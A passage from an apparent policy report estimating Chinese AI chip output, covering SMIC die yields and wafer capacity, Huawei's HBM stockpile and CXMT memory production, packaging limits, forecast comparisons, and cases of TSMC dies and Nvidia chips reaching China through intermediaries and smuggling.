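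According to the same sources, SMIC solved the problem by early 2025 with machines from two other Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, and from a Huawei factory in Dongguan. SiEn and Pensun had told their American suppliers that they would make only less advanced chips. An analyst relying on export records would have placed these machines in the wrong factories. Once SMIC had the machines, CSIS expected the size of SMIC's 7 nm factory, which satellites can measure, to become the limit on output.

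SMIC is also becoming less central to Huawei's chip supply. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei is adding two plants of unclear ownership, which could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines do now. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing its two newest processes to Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, on government orders. Hua Hong should reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

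### From wafers to working dies

For a wafer of diameter d and a die of area A, a common approximation is:

dies per wafer = πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. The Ascend 910C has two processor dies of about 665 square millimeters each. For a standard 300-millimeter wafer, the formula gives 106 − 26 = 80 dies, which is also CSIS's estimate. The newer Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimeters each, and 143 fit on a wafer.

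If defects fall on the wafer at random and any defect ruins a die, the yield is:

yield = exp(−A × D)

Here D is the number of defects per square centimeter. At an illustrative 0.2, the yield is exp(−6.65 × 0.2) = 26 percent for the larger die and exp(−4 × 0.2) = 45 percent for the smaller one. A wafer then provides about 21 good larger dies or 64 good smaller ones. The table shows how many chips 10,000 wafers a month would be enough for, before packaging losses.

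| Defects per cm² | 910C die yield | 910C chips per month | 950 die yield | 950 chips per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 206,000 | 67% | 479,000 |
| 0.2 | 26% | 106,000 | 45% | 321,000 |
| 0.3 | 14% | 54,000 | 30% | 215,000 |

Halving the defects from 0.2 to 0.1 nearly doubles 910C output but raises 950 output by only half. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies for the 950 to improve its yield. Each 950 has only about half the computing power of an H100, while a 910C has 0.76 times that of an H100. But at 0.2 defects, the same wafers would provide about 160,000 H100e a month if made into 950s and 80,000 if made into 910Cs. The 950's real advantage is probably smaller, because SMIC makes it on N+3, a newer and more complicated process that is likely to have more defects.

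The formula also underestimates the yield of large dies. Real defects tend to cluster, so they spoil fewer dies than the same number scattered at random, and designers can include spare circuits to replace faulty ones.

### What yield SMIC achieves

SMIC keeps its yield secret. In early 2025 a source told CSIS that about 20 percent of Ascend dies were fully functional. The Financial Times had reported 40 percent, which CSIS's sources disputed. CSIS suggests that the higher figure may include dies that work at reduced performance. If so, both figures could be right, and an analyst would need to know whether Huawei uses such dies. CSIS says demand for them is low.

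Zafar reports in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* that Morgan Stanley expected a yield of 30 percent in 2025 and 70 percent by 2027. For a 665-square-millimeter die, the formula converts these yields to 0.18 and 0.05 defects per square centimeter. The forecast seems optimistic because SMIC would have to eliminate about 70 percent of its defects in two years. Tom's Hardware gives a reported yield of only 20 percent for two AI chips from Cambricon, a Chinese competitor of Huawei.

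Phone processors provide a rough check. CSIS puts SMIC's yield on Huawei's phone chips at 50 to 70 percent, and one of these chips, the Kirin 9020, measures 137 square millimeters. If 70 percent of Kirin 9020s work, the formula predicts a yield of 18 percent for the larger Ascend die, close to what CSIS's source said. If only 50 percent work, it predicts 3.5 percent, so the moderate uncertainty about the phone chip's yield produces a fivefold uncertainty about the Ascend's.

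The evidence from 2026 is mostly indirect. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC still gets substantially fewer good dies from each 7 nm wafer than TSMC. CFR, an American think tank, says the weaker performance of Huawei's 2026 chip may be a sign that Chinese factories are struggling to make powerful chips in quantity. That fits Epoch AI's explanation for the smaller dies. But Huawei must have settled the design well before production began, so the design is weak evidence of SMIC's current yield.

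A teardown can show a die's size, the process used to make it and often its manufacturer. The manufacturer matters because Huawei made many 910Cs from TSMC dies it had ordered through intermediaries, and these shouldn't count as SMIC's output. A teardown can't show how many chips failed testing, because the chips on sale have already passed.

### Why capacity estimates disagree

Published wafer figures count different things, such as SMIC's capacity or China's output. Patel and colleagues estimated SMIC's capacity for 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, and called this conservative. In February 2026 TrendForce cited a Nikkei report that put China's output at fewer than 20,000. The investment bank Jefferies had expected SMIC to have nearly 50,000 in 2025, according to The National's *China's AI chip production and development continues at rapid pace* (2025).

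| Source | Wafers per month | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 20,000 in late 2024 | SMIC's 7 nm production |
| The National, from Jefferies | nearly 50,000 in 2025 | SMIC's capacity for advanced chips |
| Patel and colleagues | 45,000 at the end of 2025 | SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below |
| Tom's Hardware | 30,000–50,000 in 2025 | Combined capacity at 22 nm and below |
| TrendForce, from Nikkei | fewer than 20,000 in early 2026 | China's output at 7 nm and possibly 5 nm |
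| Zafar, from Morgan Stanley | 7,000 in 2025 | SMIC's wafers for AI chips |

Installed capacity is what a factory's machines could process. Usable capacity is what the factory can process in practice, given its slowest step and supply of parts. Allocated capacity is the share that goes to one product. Patel and colleagues' figure may be close to installed capacity, since SMIC had planned about 42,500 wafers a month for its 7 nm factory. Nikkei's figure is for output, which is lower than installed capacity if some machines are idle or newly installed.

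Processing time explains part of the gap. Wafers take about six months to process at SMIC, so those finished in February 2026 were started around August 2025. If capacity grew steadily from 20,000 to 45,000 during 2025, it was about 35,000 in August, still far above Nikkei's figure. The Tom's Hardware figures also make 45,000 look high, because they leave little or no room for SMIC's 14 nm lines. But Nikkei's sources may have used old information, since their figure is close to CSIS's for late 2024. Until better evidence appears, an analyst should use the whole range.

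SMIC's accounts are of limited use for estimating its advanced chip output because the utilization rate they give covers all its factories. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that the company used 93.7 percent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026. AnySilicon puts total capacity at 1.097 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month, or about 488,000 of the 12-inch (300-millimeter) wafers used for AI chips. Advanced chips would account for only 4 to 9 percent of that capacity, so their production lines could be half idle without much effect on the average.

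The accounts are more useful for judging China's plans. Nikkei's sources said China aims to reach 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one to two years, at least 80,000 more than it had. SMIC added capacity for about 8,000 12-inch wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026. Even if all of that was for advanced chips, SMIC alone would need ten quarters at that rate to add 80,000. The target therefore depends on much faster construction, or on large contributions from Hua Hong and the Huawei-linked plants.

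How factories allocate their capacity causes even larger disagreements. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes strong competition for the same lines, which also make phone processors. Morgan Stanley's 7,000 wafers a month, at 78 dies per wafer and a 30 percent yield, would give about 2 million good dies in 2025. JP Morgan expected Huawei to get only 600,000 to 650,000 large dies from Chinese factories that year, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. Patel and colleagues' forecast for SMIC works out at about 2.5 million, about four times JP Morgan's figure.

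Estimates can also seem to conflict when one measures capacity and the other counts chips. The National contrasts Jefferies' forecast with a US official's estimate that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025. If these were all 910Cs, they would need 400,000 good dies. At a 20 percent yield, SMIC could make them from about 2,100 wafers a month, or 4 percent of the capacity Jefferies forecast. Both figures could be correct if nearly all the capacity went to other products or stood idle.

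The same arithmetic shows a mistake in SemiAnalysis's report. Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers a month are enough for "millions of Ascend die per month", but that many wafers hold only 1.6 million Ascend dies, including the defective ones. 3DTested puts the output from 20,000 wafers a month at several million chips a year, which is possible if the yield is good.

### Eight months from wafer to chip

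JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about six months to process a wafer, and that packaging and assembly take another two. Tom's Hardware compares this eight-month total with about three months at TSMC, but three months is roughly how long TSMC takes to process the wafer alone. Packaging adds one to two months, which brings TSMC's total to four to five.

3DTested attributes SMIC's slow pace mainly to repeated patterning, but adds that TSMC's first 7 nm processes also relied on DUV and were much faster. SMIC may have too few suitable lithography machines, or its factory may be less efficient. Either would mean wafers spend much of the six months waiting, which is a reason to suspect SMIC's usable capacity is well below its installed capacity.

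The delay matters most when a factory is expanding. CSIS's sources expected SMIC's capacity to grow from 20,000 to 50,000 wafers a month during 2025. If it grew steadily, the chips finished at the end of December would come from wafers started at the end of April, when capacity would have been 30,000. An analyst who used December's capacity would overestimate that month's chip output by two-thirds.

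A long production time also gives a foreign government more warning. If it detects new machines arriving at SMIC, it has at least eight months before the first AI chips made with them can reach a data center.

### China's own lithography machines

Foreign sales records will become less informative as China builds more of its own machines. In July 2026 The Straits Times reported that Shanghai Aishengna had started mass production of immersion DUV machines. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) says the company has delivered its first five and chip factories are testing them. A month earlier, according to ChinaTechNews.com, the AI Futures Project had forecast that China would not make such machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. China already appears to be ahead of that forecast, although five machines are not yet commercial scale.

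At the rates in the earlier example, five machines could support about 11,000 wafers a month at 7 nm if they were as fast as ASML's and could align each pattern with the previous one to within a few nanometers. Passing tests for 28 nm chips would not prove that they meet these requirements. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, gives 2038 as the date for the first viable Chinese machine capable of 7 nm. In November another Shanghai company, SMEE, said that Chinese suppliers provide more than 90 percent of the key components in its machines for printing wafers, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). SMEE also said these machines were moving into volume production. The share of Chinese parts does not show how precise the machines are or how many SMEE can build.

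Foreign governments might still be able to track production through photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that factories put on a wafer before each exposure. James reports that Chinese suppliers have less than 1 percent of the market for the type that immersion machines use. Foreign suppliers' sales to China should therefore rise with the number of exposures, whoever built the machines. Photoresist also has a limited shelf life, so Chinese factories can't stockpile it for years as they did with machines. However, sales records would not separate AI chips from phone chips or memory.

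## Huawei's chip output estimated from memory and packaging

SMIC can probably make more processor dies than Huawei can turn into finished chips, because each chip also needs memory and a place on a packaging line. With packaging capacity as a third limit, the earlier formula for output becomes:

finished chips = packaging yield × the smallest of (good dies ÷ 2, memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip, packages the assembly lines can start)

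The division by two applies to the Ascend 910C and 950, but not to the older 910B, which has only one processor die. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs. But they forecast that Huawei would ship only 805,000 chips, because it lacked the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for more.

### The stockpile of foreign memory

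China bought most of its HBM just before US export restrictions took effect at the end of 2024. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung alone supplied 11.4 million stacks, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the rules and their enforcement. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to about 13 million. Each stack holds 16 gigabytes and a 910C has 128, so it needs eight stacks:

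13 million ÷ 8 ≈ 1.6 million 910Cs

That figure assumes that Huawei got every stack and that no chip failed in packaging. Epoch AI starts from the same 13 million stacks but assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of them and that 80 percent of its packages work. A failed package wastes the memory inside it, so the stockpile is then enough for only about 1 million chips:

13 million × 0.8 × 0.8 ÷ 8 ≈ 1 million

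By the end of 2025 Huawei had used up much of this memory. Epoch AI estimates that it had made 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight, or 6.08 million stacks in working chips. Huawei's share of the stockpile was 10.4 million stacks, so the remainder could still produce:

(10.4 million × 0.8 − 6.08 million) ÷ 8 = 280,000 910Cs

This result is very sensitive to the packaging yield because it is a small difference between two large numbers. At a yield of 90 percent, Huawei would have had memory for 410,000 more chips, and at 60 percent, for only 20,000 more. Satellites can't settle the question, since a memory stack is about a centimeter across and millions fit in an ordinary warehouse.

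### Epoch AI's model for 2026

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated Huawei's output for the year by matching each chip to memory that fits it. Adding up all of Huawei's memory wouldn't work, because some stacks fit only certain chips. The 950DT, for example, needs four 24-gigabyte stacks, so the old 16-gigabyte stacks are useful only for the 910C. The table's H100e figures count a 950 as about half an H100 and a 910C as 0.76 of one.

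| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | HBM left over from 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The rows add up to 1.5 million chips, or 870,000 H100e, and Epoch AI's own total is 880,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100e, so Huawei's output in H100e would be 3.8 percent of Nvidia's. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, attribute the gap to Huawei making a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with about a seventh of the performance.

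Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because half of Epoch's total, the 750,000 950PRs, comes from a report of Huawei's plans rather than a count of parts.

The 950DT figures look too high. CFi.CN's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026), which summarizes a research note for investors, repeats the target of 750,000 950PRs but forecasts that the 950DT won't ship in volume until the end of 2026 or early 2027. If all the 950DTs slipped into 2027, Huawei's 2026 output would fall to 1.18 million chips, or about 720,000 H100e.

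Smuggling is the least certain part of the model, and Epoch AI calls its estimate "highly speculative". Epoch AI looked at two distributors of Samsung products that allegedly sold restricted HBM to China, and counted their revenue above the usual level as smuggling revenue. It converted the money to memory at $15 per gigabyte and assumed that 80 percent went to Huawei. By this estimate, HBM smuggled in 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 910Cs, which raises the 280,000 to the 430,000 in the table.

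The price of $15 per gigabyte, or $360 for a 24-gigabyte stack, may also be out of date. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information in which a Shenzhen broker says that a unit of HBM3E, a recent generation, now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is a 24-gigabyte stack and the distributors' prices rose as steeply, the same revenue would represent only about one-eleventh as much memory.

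Customs records are little help, because one smuggling route disguises the memory. A smuggler's company designs processors too weak to be useful in data centers, and packaging firms outside China attach restricted HBM to them. The packages enter Hong Kong under the export code for the processor. Couriers take them to the mainland, where workshops heat them until the memory comes off, damaging many stacks. Stan quotes TechRadar's objection that the report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes.

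### A chip designed around the shortage

Because Huawei's 950PR uses slower memory, HBM limits the company's total output less. Epoch AI thinks this memory resembles LPDDR, the low-power type found in phones and laptops. A photograph said to show the chip supports this, because the memory sits too far from the processor dies to be HBM. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has plenty of LPDDR. TrendForce reports that LPDDR provided 66 percent of CXMT's main revenue in its 2026 interim accounts.

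The 950PR can move 1.6 terabytes of data a second to and from its memory, half as much as a 910C and 40 percent as much as a 950DT. Huawei designed it for the first stage of answering a request, when the model processes the prompt. That stage takes a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data fetched. Generating the answer requires fetching the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so a chip with slow memory is idle much of the time.

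The supply of dies would allow far more of these chips. At the illustrative rate of 0.2 defects per square centimeter used earlier, 10,000 wafers a month provide enough dies for 321,000 950s each month. With a packaging yield of 80 percent, Huawei could make all 750,000 950PRs from about three months of that production. An analyst who counted only HBM would miss these chips.

In 2025, Patel and colleagues considered slower memory but judged it unsuitable for the leading language models and for large-scale inference. They concluded that Huawei could not make even 1 million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They may have been right about the performance, but Huawei decided to build chips with slower memory anyway. H100e doesn't reflect this difference in performance, because it gives a 950PR the same value as a 950DT. The 1.5 million chips are therefore probably less useful than their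 880,000 H100e suggest.

### CXMT's HBM production

As the stockpile runs out, Huawei depends increasingly on HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC. In the most detailed public account, *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate that CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. They expect this to rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028.

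Epoch AI bases its estimate of 240,000 950DTs on these figures, but assumes that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Wafers that CXMT starts after July 2026 therefore don't count toward that year's output. Together, this delay and the gradual growth in capacity cut the estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

The estimate also depends on which chip Huawei makes. Patel and colleagues had forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million memory stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 910Cs at eight stacks each. The same number would be enough for 500,000 950DTs, which use four stacks each, if CXMT could make the larger stacks they require.

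CXMT wastes most of the wafers it uses for HBM. Wang and colleagues assume that 35 percent of the memory dies work and that 70 percent of the stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25 percent in eight-layer stacks. Taller stacks are harder to assemble, and if losses came only from independent failures at each layer, a 70 percent assembly yield for eight layers would fall to 59 percent for twelve. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites a Reuters report that puts CXMT's HBM3E yield at 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, the Korean market leader.

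A satellite image of CXMT's factory would not show how much HBM it makes, because the same lines can produce ordinary memory. CXMT has good reason to prefer ordinary memory, which yields more than three times as much capacity per wafer and currently earns higher margins. Its stock listing prospectus does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues therefore expect CXMT to expand HBM production mainly under government pressure, which is hard to forecast. Their figures imply that HBM will take about 9 percent of CXMT's wafers at the end of 2026. Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year* cites a Korean press report that CXMT is converting about 20 percent of its output to HBM.

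CXMT's accounts give only a loose upper limit on its HBM sales. According to TrendForce, LPDDR and DDR, the two ordinary types of memory, made up 97.5 percent of its main revenue, leaving at most 2.5 percent for HBM and everything else. Wang and colleagues expected revenue of more than $16 billion in the first half of 2026, so 2.5 percent would be about $400 million. At $15 per gigabyte, that would buy enough memory for 280,000 of the smaller, 96-gigabyte 950DTs. The accounts therefore do not rule out Epoch AI's estimate.

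News reports make a lower figure more likely. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. In late October, Popa reported that CXMT still expected to begin limited production within two months, and that its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. On November 25, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese company was yet producing HBM in volume and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the manufacturer.

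Prices point to a memory shortage. In September 2026, Huawei and three Chinese competitors raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs rose, according to Popa. According to Stan, Huawei has also asked some customers to find their own HBM and told some that its next flagship, the 960DT, will largely use Samsung and SK Hynix memory. At $4,000 a stack, the four HBM stacks in a 950DT would cost $16,000, not far below the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the whole chip.

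Epoch AI estimates that even if CXMT expands as fast as Wang and colleagues expect, Huawei could make only about 1 million H100e a year from Chinese HBM by 2028. That would be roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

### Packaging, the least documented step

AI chips go through two packaging steps. The first stacks memory dies to make HBM, and the second mounts the finished stacks beside the processor dies on a base with very fine wiring. Most public evidence concerns the first step. Epoch AI's model has no separate limit for the second, because Epoch assumes that memory will run out first. If capacity for the second step runs out earlier, Epoch's figures for Chinese production are only upper limits.

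Past output gives a rough minimum for packaging capacity. If Huawei finished about 800,000 chips in 2025 at a packaging yield of 80 percent, its suppliers must have started about 1 million packages. That does not show how many they could handle in 2026. The 950DT needs difficult assembly, but the 950PR may need a less demanding kind because its memory is farther from the dies. According to the research note summarized by CFi.CN, production capacity, not demand, limits the supply of 950DTs, but the summary doesn't specify whether dies, memory or packaging is scarce.

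China does have packaging experience to build on, since foreign chip companies have outsourced assembly to Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu for decades. Wang and colleagues say that CXMT has worked closely with Tongfu on HBM. Digitimes reported in October 2025 that CXMT planned to open a packaging plant in Shanghai by the end of that year. JCET showed a design for packaging HBM3E at a trade fair in 2026, according to Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. The design shows that JCET understands the process, but not that it can run it in volume.

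Foreign governments can also see less of the trade in chip-stacking tools than of the trade in lithography tools. Epoch AI lists eight types of chip-stacking tools, and export controls fully cover only one, the tools that fill the vertical connections with metal. Chinese buyers need no license for most of the others, so there are no license applications for those sales to study. But Besi, the leading maker of machines that bond individual dies to a wafer, publishes its sales to China, which rose from about 27 percent of its total in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter.

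Those sales are hard to connect to Ascend output. Besi's Chinese customers may be making other products, and Huawei does not plan to stack the processor dies of its AI chips until 2030. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Huawei's own HBM design joins five layers by bonding whole wafers. EV Group, the main supplier of machines for that method, is private and publishes no accounts. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese toolmakers are also developing their own equipment for assembling HBM. This will make foreign sales a poorer guide to output.

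### Forecasts and later estimates

The best-known forecast of Huawei's output came from Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls. He told a House subcommittee in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, as Zafar reports in *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. He also warned that China was catching up quickly, according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. The Wire China reports that Nvidia gave the government a much higher forecast of 1 million chips sold in 2025. Nvidia had a commercial interest in presenting Huawei as a strong competitor, since it wanted permission to sell its own chips in China.

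*China's AI Chip Deficit*, published in December 2025 by CFR fellow McGuire, assumed that Huawei would make 400,000 chips in 2025 and 1 million in 2026, with a high case of twice as many. At about the same time, Bloomberg reported that Huawei was preparing to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, the House Select Committee on China (2025) cited White House officials' reported conclusion that capacity for the 910C would reach "a few million" that year.

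The market research firm IDC later counted 812,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. The table compares the forecasts with this count and with Epoch AI's estimates.

| Source | 2025 | 2026 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zafar, from the Commerce Department | at most 200,000 | – | Ascend chips Huawei could make |
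| The Wire China, from Nvidia | 1 million | – | Huawei AI chips sold |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 | Chips shipped in 2025; for 2026, only 910Cs with CXMT's HBM |
| McGuire | 400,000 | 1 million | Chips made, middle case |
| Tom's Hardware, from Bloomberg | – | 600,000 | 910Cs Huawei planned to make |
| House Select Committee on China, from the White House | – | "a few million" | Capacity for making 910Cs |
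| Later estimate: Khaleej Times, from IDC | 812,000 | – | Chips shipped |
| Later estimate: Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Chips made |

The Commerce Department's figure for 2025 was about a quarter of the later estimates, McGuire's middle case was half, and Nvidia's figure was about 25 percent too high. Patel and colleagues came closest, but they published in September, when most of the year was over. Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis for much of its memory data, so IDC's count is the more independent check.

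Some of the disagreement comes from what each source counts. Each 910C contains two dies, so an analyst who mistakes a count of dies for a count of chips will double the output. CSIS's sources said that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend dies for Huawei, and CSIS concluded that these were enough for about 750,000 910Cs, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. Two million dies would make 1 million 910Cs if none were lost, so CSIS evidently expected to lose about a quarter.

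The numbers of chips made, shipped and sold also differ when a company builds up stock or when customers wait for complete systems. A chip that Huawei finishes in December may not appear in sales figures until the next year. The White House's "few million" was a figure for capacity. Epoch AI expects only 430,000 910Cs in 2026, so the White House figure was several times too high as a forecast of output.

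Analysts also make errors when they quote each other. McGuire writes that SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips in 2025, but Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast 805,000. Their figure of 250,000 to 300,000 was for 2026 and covered only chips with CXMT's memory, so McGuire may have applied it to the wrong year.

### Whether outsiders underestimate China

Past errors give some reason to think that analysts underestimate Huawei's output. An American official with access to intelligence publicly gave a figure that was about a quarter of the actual number. SemiAnalysis understood the memory shortage better than most, yet did not expect Huawei to sell hundreds of thousands of chips with slower memory. Digitimes reported in 2025 that CXMT planned to finish developing HBM3E in 2027, but CXMT is moving faster than that. Analysts also tend to count only the supplies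 they know about, so an unknown stockpile, smuggling route or packaging line makes their totals too low.

But Huawei's output in 2025 is poor evidence of what China can make by itself. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 653,000 910Cs and about 152,000 other Ascends, mostly or entirely 910Bs. At a packaging yield of 80 percent, those chips needed about 1.8 million dies, and TSMC had supplied more than 2.9 million. Most of the HBM came from Korea. So the Commerce Department could have been roughly right about what Chinese factories could make but badly wrong about how many chips Huawei would ship. For a government tracking a rival's compute, the number of chips matters more than where their parts came from.

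The errors have also gone in both directions. The White House's forecast for the 910C was one example, and CXMT's first HBM3 slipped to the second half of 2026, according to Wccftech. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has shelved its AI chip sales abroad, and the company has also asked customers to find their own memory. It would be unlikely to do either if it had a large hidden supply.

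Even a large underestimate of Huawei's output would not change the comparison with Nvidia much. If Huawei made 3 million chips in 2026, twice Epoch AI's estimate, with the same mix of models, it would still produce less than 8 percent of Nvidia's compute. An underestimate would matter more to a government looking for hidden data centers. If Huawei made 2 million chips instead of 1.5 million, the extra 500,000 would add about 290,000 H100e, enough to fill more than three data centers the size of Horinger.

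## Chips China obtained through intermediaries and smuggling

Many of the Ascend chips that Huawei shipped in 2025 contained dies made by TSMC in Taiwan. US export controls barred TSMC from making dies for Huawei, but other companies placed the orders. Smugglers have also brought large numbers of Nvidia chips into China, and Chinese developers rent others abroad. An analyst who counts only licensed imports and the output of Chinese factories will miss all of this computing power.

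### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

Early reports named SMIC as the manufacturer of Huawei's Ascend 910B, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. By October 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights had taken a 910B apart and found a TSMC die inside. Huawei was already selling the chip in 2023, so outsiders had the manufacturer wrong for roughly a year. After the discovery, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, TSMC informed the American and Taiwanese governments and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose orders matched the die. Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* reports that Sophgo denied ever doing business with Huawei.

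According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, Huawei received all of the more than 2 million dies that CSIS's sources attributed to TSMC. At about 80 dies per wafer, 2 million dies take at least 25,000 wafers, more than SMIC was processing at 7 nm in a month. If Huawei put all the dies into 910Cs without losing any, 2 million would provide 760,000 H100e, and the 2.9 million that Patel and colleagues estimated would provide 1.1 million H100e.

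Few industries are as concentrated as advanced chipmaking. TSMC knew from its own records who had ordered the dies and what the design looked like, but not who would end up with them. Analysts who thought SMIC had made the dies overestimated what Chinese factories could produce.

The teardown did not show how many 910Bs each manufacturer made. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* said outsiders did not know how many SMIC had made. A teardown identifies the maker of only the chip examined, so estimating the split would take many samples from different batches. Teardowns can also come late. TechInsights (2025) announced its first analyses of the 910C in August 2025, and Huawei shipped an estimated 653,000 of them that year.

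### Evidence of smuggled Nvidia chips

Public trade records show only a small part of the smuggling, because a search finds only shipments whose paperwork names the chips, and some smugglers label them as tea or toys. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched these records and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. In Chinese government records covering about six months, it found universities and research institutes buying another 56 chips. The Financial Times estimated from sales contracts and company filings that at least $1 billion worth had reached China in about three months of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*.

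Prosecutors can obtain messages, bank records and testimony, so their cases usually give better figures. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes false paperwork and shipments through third countries. In the largest case, prosecutors allege that several people connected to the American company Super Micro sold $2.5 billion worth of its servers to a front company that was sending them on to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) converts that sum to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e.

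Even this indictment does not establish how many servers reached China. It states explicitly only that servers worth $510 million arrived there in April and May 2025, although another passage says that most of the servers went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that the servers that reached China were worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. A consultant to Super Micro has pleaded guilty, according to MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US*, but one of the company's founders denies the charges.

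The same case shows that an inspection can give a false count. In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's site. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that prosecutors allege these were nonworking dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. Before a later inspection by the US Commerce Department, the consultant and others allegedly used a hair dryer to swap the serial-number stickers. A foreign government that relied on the inspection report would have concluded that all 2,107 servers were in Southeast Asia.

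Another way to detect smuggling is to compare a company's purchases with the chips it can show. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and late 2025, but Nvidia's staff found only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as 111,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The missing processors may be in China, in storage or at a site that Nvidia did not visit, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none went to China.

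Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, discussed the Megaspeed case before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, and said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, which he had long denied. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Nvidia had learned Megaspeed did not want it to examine some of the chips, and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang also said Nvidia had found no evidence that chips sent to Malaysia were diverted, according to Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* (2026). AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry had begun checking in November whether Megaspeed's local unit had re-exported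 any chips.

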